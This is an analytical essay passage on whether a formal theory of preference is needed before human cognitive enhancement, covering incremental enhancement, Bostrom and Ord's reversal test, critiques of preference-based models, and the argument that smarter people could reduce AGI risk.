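Wei Dai became less sure that the problem was real. If we understood what kind of thing a preference is, we might see what a correct method has to do, even before using it on anybody. This would help somewhat. For example, if we knew that a preference must be a consistent ranking, we could rule out any method that reports circular preferences. But we still couldn't choose among the remaining consistent rankings, which could include both of Nora's.

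The circle matters less where different methods agree. Any sensible reading of Nora's brain will show that she doesn't want to be in pain and does want her friends to be well. The choice of method matters for things like the choir, where her reflection and her feelings conflict.

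## Is a formal theory of preference needed before people are enhanced?

Nobody can yet read a person's preferences from her brain, and philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing between her earlier and later selves. Some people conclude that enhancement should wait. In a 2010 online debate about making uploads cleverer, one participant argued that we can't hold a person's preferences constant if we don't understand what a preference is. Rules of thumb might work for ordinary people and fail for minds unlike any we know. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

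1. Enhancement may change a person's final preferences.
2. We can judge whether such a change is good only by some standard.
3. Informal judgement can't provide the standard, because enhancement changes the people who judge.
4. So we need a precise standard, based on a formal theory of preference, before we enhance anyone.

The argument's first step is true but weak. Electrodes changed one man's taste in music, but parenthood and emigration also change what people want, and people don't wait for a formal theory before doing either. A supporter of uploading objected in the debate that the argument showed things might go wrong, but not how likely that was.

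The second step is harder to deny, but a standard doesn't have to cover every case. If a man came out of brain surgery indifferent to his children's pain, his family would know without a theory that something had gone wrong. The case of Nora, who would lose her love of the choir and gain a love of mathematics, is less clear, but a mistake there would also be less serious. The troubling cases are those where the loss is serious and hard to see, such as a slight fall in concern for strangers.

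The third step conflicts with long experience, though it is much more plausible for a whole society than for one patient. Schools have always influenced what children want, and psychiatrists prescribe drugs that alter moods and sometimes desires. Both manage without a formal theory by asking for consent, watching for side effects and listening to relatives. But these safeguards depend on most people staying the same. A psychiatrist who notices that her patient has become reckless isn't taking the drug herself. If a whole society took a powerful treatment within a few years, there might be nobody unaffected left to notice such changes.

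Even if informal judgement fails, a formal theory would help only if people could use it to identify their final preferences, recognise those preferences after their concepts had changed, and distinguish good changes from damage. Expected utility theory can't make that last distinction, because it fits a father both while he loves his children and after he stops. People would have to get the theory right by informal judgement before they were enhanced. This is less circular than it sounds, because enhancement would not yet have altered their judgement, just as Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens.

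Unenhanced people might also find the theory too hard to work out. tsvibt points out that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, and that people's values depend partly on what they understand. If the theory is too hard for anyone but enhanced people, requiring it before enhancement would prevent both.

The four steps also leave out the cost of waiting. Suppose that enhancing people without a theory has a 10% chance of ruining their values, and that a theory would remove this risk. Suppose also that enhanced people would prevent some other catastrophe, equally bad, that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. If the theory takes 20 years, the chance of that catastrophe while we wait is

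1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is slightly better than taking the 10% risk now. If the theory takes 30 years, the chance is about 14%, and waiting is worse. The numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to wait needs some estimate of how long the theory will take.

### Enhancing people in small steps

One compromise is to make a small change, check the result and decide whether to continue. Its defenders in the 2010 debate hoped that each step would bring people closer to what they really wanted. Their opponent replied that errors would not correct themselves, because someone whose preferences had shifted would not want to shift them back. Later changes would start from her new preferences and could take her further from her original ones.

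Suppose Nora has a hundred treatments, and each moves her concern for strangers by one point. If each is equally likely to raise or lower it, she will typically end up about 10 points (√100) from where she started. If they all lower it, she will end up 100 points lower. The table compares two ways for doctors to correct the drift.

| What doctors do after each treatment | Typical final distance if the changes are random | Final distance if they all go the same way |
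|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Undo a fifth of the latest change | 8 | 80 |
| Undo a fifth of the total change since the start | 1.3 | 4 |

Comparing Nora with how she was last month reveals little, because each month's change may be small even when the total is large. It is much more useful to compare her with how she was before the first treatment. Gandhi's series of pills is dangerous for the same reason, since each pill made him only slightly more willing to kill. A clinic that wants to proceed in steps should therefore keep a detailed record of the original Nora, including her choices, her reasons and what her friends say about her.

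However, automatic correction would also undo improvements. If Nora came to care more about strangers because she had learned how they live, her earlier self would probably not want doctors to reverse the change. So the doctors should use the record to find changes that need explaining. They can do this without a formal theory, though someone still has to decide which explanations are good enough.

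That person shouldn't be Nora alone, since she may be pleased with a change that her earlier self would have hated. She could agree in advance to let a panel of unenhanced people stop the programme by refusing her the next treatment. This is much easier to justify than reversing the last treatment, which might mean treating a competent adult against her will.

Many enhancements are also hard to reverse. A drug wears off, and doctors can switch off an electrode, but nobody can take back an education or the genes a child was born with. Fully checking the results of embryo selection takes a generation each time.

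Another participant in the debate suggested enhancing a large and varied group, so that its members could correct anyone whose judgment went wrong. This works if the treatment affects people in different ways, but if it makes all of them slightly less caring, they may agree that nothing is wrong.

### The reversal test

These precautions treat people's present condition as the safe starting point. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, about 60% kept their service and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the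 other group, 58% kept their unreliable service and 6% chose the reliable one.

Some of these customers may have adapted to what they had, which isn't necessarily irrational. But Bostrom and Ord are interested in judgements about what would be good for everyone, and being used to something is a poor reason to think it is best.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. We ask them whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is better than those just above and below it. A quantity that can take many values is unlikely to be at such a point by luck, so they need to explain why intelligence is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

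The reversal test doesn't favour every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might be pointless, because buildings, clothes and vehicles fit people's present heights and extra height would bring no obvious benefit. An opponent of enhancement can also pass the test by accepting that the opposite change would be good. In another online discussion, one participant argued that, apart from outside threats such as asteroids, humanity would be safer if it were less intelligent, since no chimpanzee has ever endangered its whole species by pursuing what it wanted.

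Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations of why the present level might be best, and reject them all:

- Evolution may have found the best level, as Algernon's law suggests. But what suited our ancestors may not be best for people today.
- The change may be too disruptive. Schools might have to rewrite their lessons, for example, but they would do this once and the benefits would last.
- The results may be too uncertain. But they could also be better than anyone expects. An early ancestor with a much smaller brain could not have foreseen poetry, and cleverer people might prevent other disasters.
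- We may have no duty to create people with better lives. But enhancement could also benefit people who already exist, or who will exist anyway.

They then offer a second test, the double reversal test. In this scenario, a chemical has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists can offset the damage exactly with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why raising it directly would be bad.

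The story is persuasive partly because nobody's preferences change in it. If people also lost interest in their children as the poison cleared, adding a little more poison might not seem so absurd.

Changed preferences could also explain why the present level of intelligence seems best. Nora judges every possible change by her current preferences, so naturally those preferences look good to her. If any interference with her brain would change them, she could consistently refuse to become either more or less intelligent.

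Whether this justifies refusing a small enhancement depends on how quickly the disturbance grows. Suppose that, by her present preferences, each IQ point is worth 1 to Nora. If a change in either direction costs her 1.2 per point in disturbed preferences, ten extra points are worth 10 − 12 = −2, and she should stay as she is. But suppose small changes disturb her preferences very little and large ones disturb them a lot, so that the cost is 0.02 times the square of the change:

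| Change in IQ | Value of the change in ability | Cost of disturbed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 2 | −12 |
| +10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| +25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| +50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| +105 | 105 | 220.5 | −115.5 |

On this assumption she should accept a gain of 25 points but refuse tsvibt's goal of seven standard deviations, or 105 points. An opponent of all enhancement would have to argue that even small gains do disproportionate damage, and there is little sign of this in the studies of schooling. Bostrom and Ord also say that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point.

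Others reply that people and institutions have adapted to the present level of intelligence. In the 2009 debate about raising IQ, one commenter imagined everyone becoming more truthful overnight. This apparent improvement might cause chaos at first, because courts and other institutions have developed around a certain amount of lying. The commenter later conceded that a sudden change can still be an improvement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* applies the same reasoning to dangerous technology. A fast rise in intelligence could disrupt whatever ability societies now have to regulate such technology, because that ability is adapted to people as they are.

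This is a good argument for moving slowly. It doesn't show that the present level would still be best once institutions had time to adjust, unless the disruption led to an irreversible disaster.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the test proves. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, responds to the test with an argument against genetic enhancement. Opponents of enhancement might also draw on G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Nora might feel this way about her love of singing, and the feeling need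 not be a bias.

### Is preference the right thing to formalise?

A theory of preference might not be enough to protect what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI researchers who treat human values as preferences for a machine to satisfy. Several of its objections apply equally to enhancement.

One concerns how researchers model mistakes. They often assume that people choose somewhat at random, but choose better options more often. In symbols, the probability of choosing option c is

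P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

Here EU(c) is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. Nora's tea had an expected utility of 6 and her coffee 2. She chooses tea about 73% of the time if β is 0.25, and about 98% of the time if β is 1.

This suggests defining a safe enhancement as one that raises β and leaves the utilities unchanged. That definition assumes mistakes are random, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose Nora exaggerates the risk of coffee because she once read a frightening story about it. If a treatment cures her of this habit, she will drink more coffee, and a researcher whose model allows only for random mistakes may wrongly conclude that she now minds heart damage less.

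A deeper objection is that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. Suppose the value two women each place on their choir falls from 10 to 2. One has realised that the conductor bullies weaker singers, and the other no longer cares about her friends. Their numbers change in the same way, but most of us would welcome the first change and worry about the second. To tell them apart, we need what philosophers call thick concepts, such as cruelty and loyalty, which both describe and evaluate an action.

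Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common measure. Nora may be unable to say how much understanding would make up for a lost friendship, and giving each life a single number would hide this. They add that a person can be rational without following expected utility theory.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes judging AI systems by standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should behave as a good assistant would. We could treat enhancement clinics similarly. A good clinic would tell patients the truth, follow them up for years and refuse to make them dependent on its products. Medicine already relies on standards like these, and applying them doesn't require comparing a patient's selves before and after enhancement on a common scale.

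But a clinic also has a duty not to harm its patients, and whether losing the choir harms Nora depends partly on whose preferences count. The people who negotiate the standards will bring their own preferences, and enhanced people may later want to renegotiate. Nora also has to decide whether to have the treatment, and her role as a patient doesn't settle that.

A defender of formal theories can also answer that these objections apply mainly to theories that give each life a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest using ranges or lists of numbers, or rankings with gaps. Suppose we score each of Nora's possible lives separately for friendship and understanding:

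| Life | Friendship | Understanding | Compared with her present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present life | 9 | 2 | – |
| Successful enhancement | 4 | 9 | No ranking |
| Failed enhancement | 4 | 2 | Worse |

If we count one life as better than another only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, this theory rules out the failed enhancement and lets Nora decide about the successful one. It could serve as a safety check even though it doesn't settle every case. It still relies on thick concepts to decide what counts as friendship, and it leaves out anything that only her enhanced self could value. But a partial theory seems much more achievable than a complete one, and it might prevent many of the worst mistakes.

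### Smarter people as a route to safer AI

The harm from waiting matters most to people who hope enhancement will prevent a disaster. tsvibt hopes that cleverer people will reduce the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work. tsvibt assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless researchers first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI act as people intend. Many researchers think this is too pessimistic, but what enhanced people would do also matters under milder assumptions.

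tsvibt applies the reversal test to this danger. Making people less intelligent would probably not reduce the danger, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so greater intelligence would probably help. The more interesting argument is that good outcomes usually require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, a reckless company can keep trying to build AGI until it succeeds, whereas people who want it to be safe may have only one chance. Extra intelligence should therefore help the careful more than the reckless.

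tsvibt also expects enhanced people to want different things from AI. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on a machine to do it. Cleverer AI researchers might also take the danger more seriously. Someone who understands how viruses spread is afraid of a used needle, though the virus is invisible. In the same way, a researcher who understood AI well enough might feel a danger that others find abstract. This would mostly be a change of belief, since nearly everyone already wants to stay alive.

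*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why enhancement might increase the danger instead. tsvibt doesn't believe many of them, but admits that some are worrying. One is that greater intelligence may speed up AI development more than regulation. New kinds of AI depend on difficult ideas, which cleverer people would supply, while regulation depends more on explaining the danger to busy politicians and waiting for them to act.

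Society's ways of instilling values may also not work on enhanced people. Parents and teachers have learned how to bring up ordinary children, but they may not understand a vastly cleverer child, find her suitable friends or notice when she is lying. She might also decide that the society around her is too foolish to deserve her loyalty. The evidence from within the normal range of intelligence is less alarming. In the Minnesota study, the brightest students' values changed most at university, perhaps because they absorbed more of what it taught. But children far outside that range might respond differently.

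The list also includes the danger of capability without wisdom. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. IQ is easier to measure than wisdom, so enhancers would probably raise IQ first. One commenter on another post proposed subsidising cognitive enhancement only for people who also accepted moral enhancement. That would require defining moral improvement, which is at least as hard as defining preference.

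A commenter on the list suggested that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Millions of people have IQs above 145 (six or seven million, by the commenter's revised estimate), but almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. If enhanced people were the same, they might create harder problems without getting better at choosing which to solve.

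The observation is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that the link is weak. Suppose one in 10,000 people with very high IQs worked on AI risk, compared with one in a million of everyone else. The first group would be a hundred times as likely to work on it, even though almost none of them did. Many clever people may also have considered the risk and judged it small. tsvibt called the question a good one and guessed that the answer would still favour enhancement, together with good parenting and a healthier intellectual culture for enhanced children.

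A formal theory of preference wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how particular people will turn out. It would also be less useful as a safeguard for the method tsvibt thinks most likely to work, because an embryo has no preferences to alter. The theory might still help parents decide what sort of child to hope for, but waiting for it would delay a method that is already very slow.

tsvibt guesses that, with between $200 million and $1 billion, researchers could develop strong embryo-based methods in five to ten years. The first children would then need another 20 to 25 years to grow up and start work, so they would arrive between about 2051 and 2061. A commenter expected gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points to take around 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood first. The same commenter expected AI to surpass people in between 6 and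 30 years.

During 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures and did a growing share of the leading AI companies' own research, which makes the later dates for AGI look less likely. tsvibt argues that AGI still has a substantial chance of taking many decades, and that starting human enhancement sooner would help if it does. But on shorter timelines, children conceived now will grow up too late to affect how people build the first AGI.

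Methods that work on adults, such as brain implants, could in theory produce results much sooner. But they would change people who already have preferences, so the argument for developing a formal theory first is strongest for these methods.
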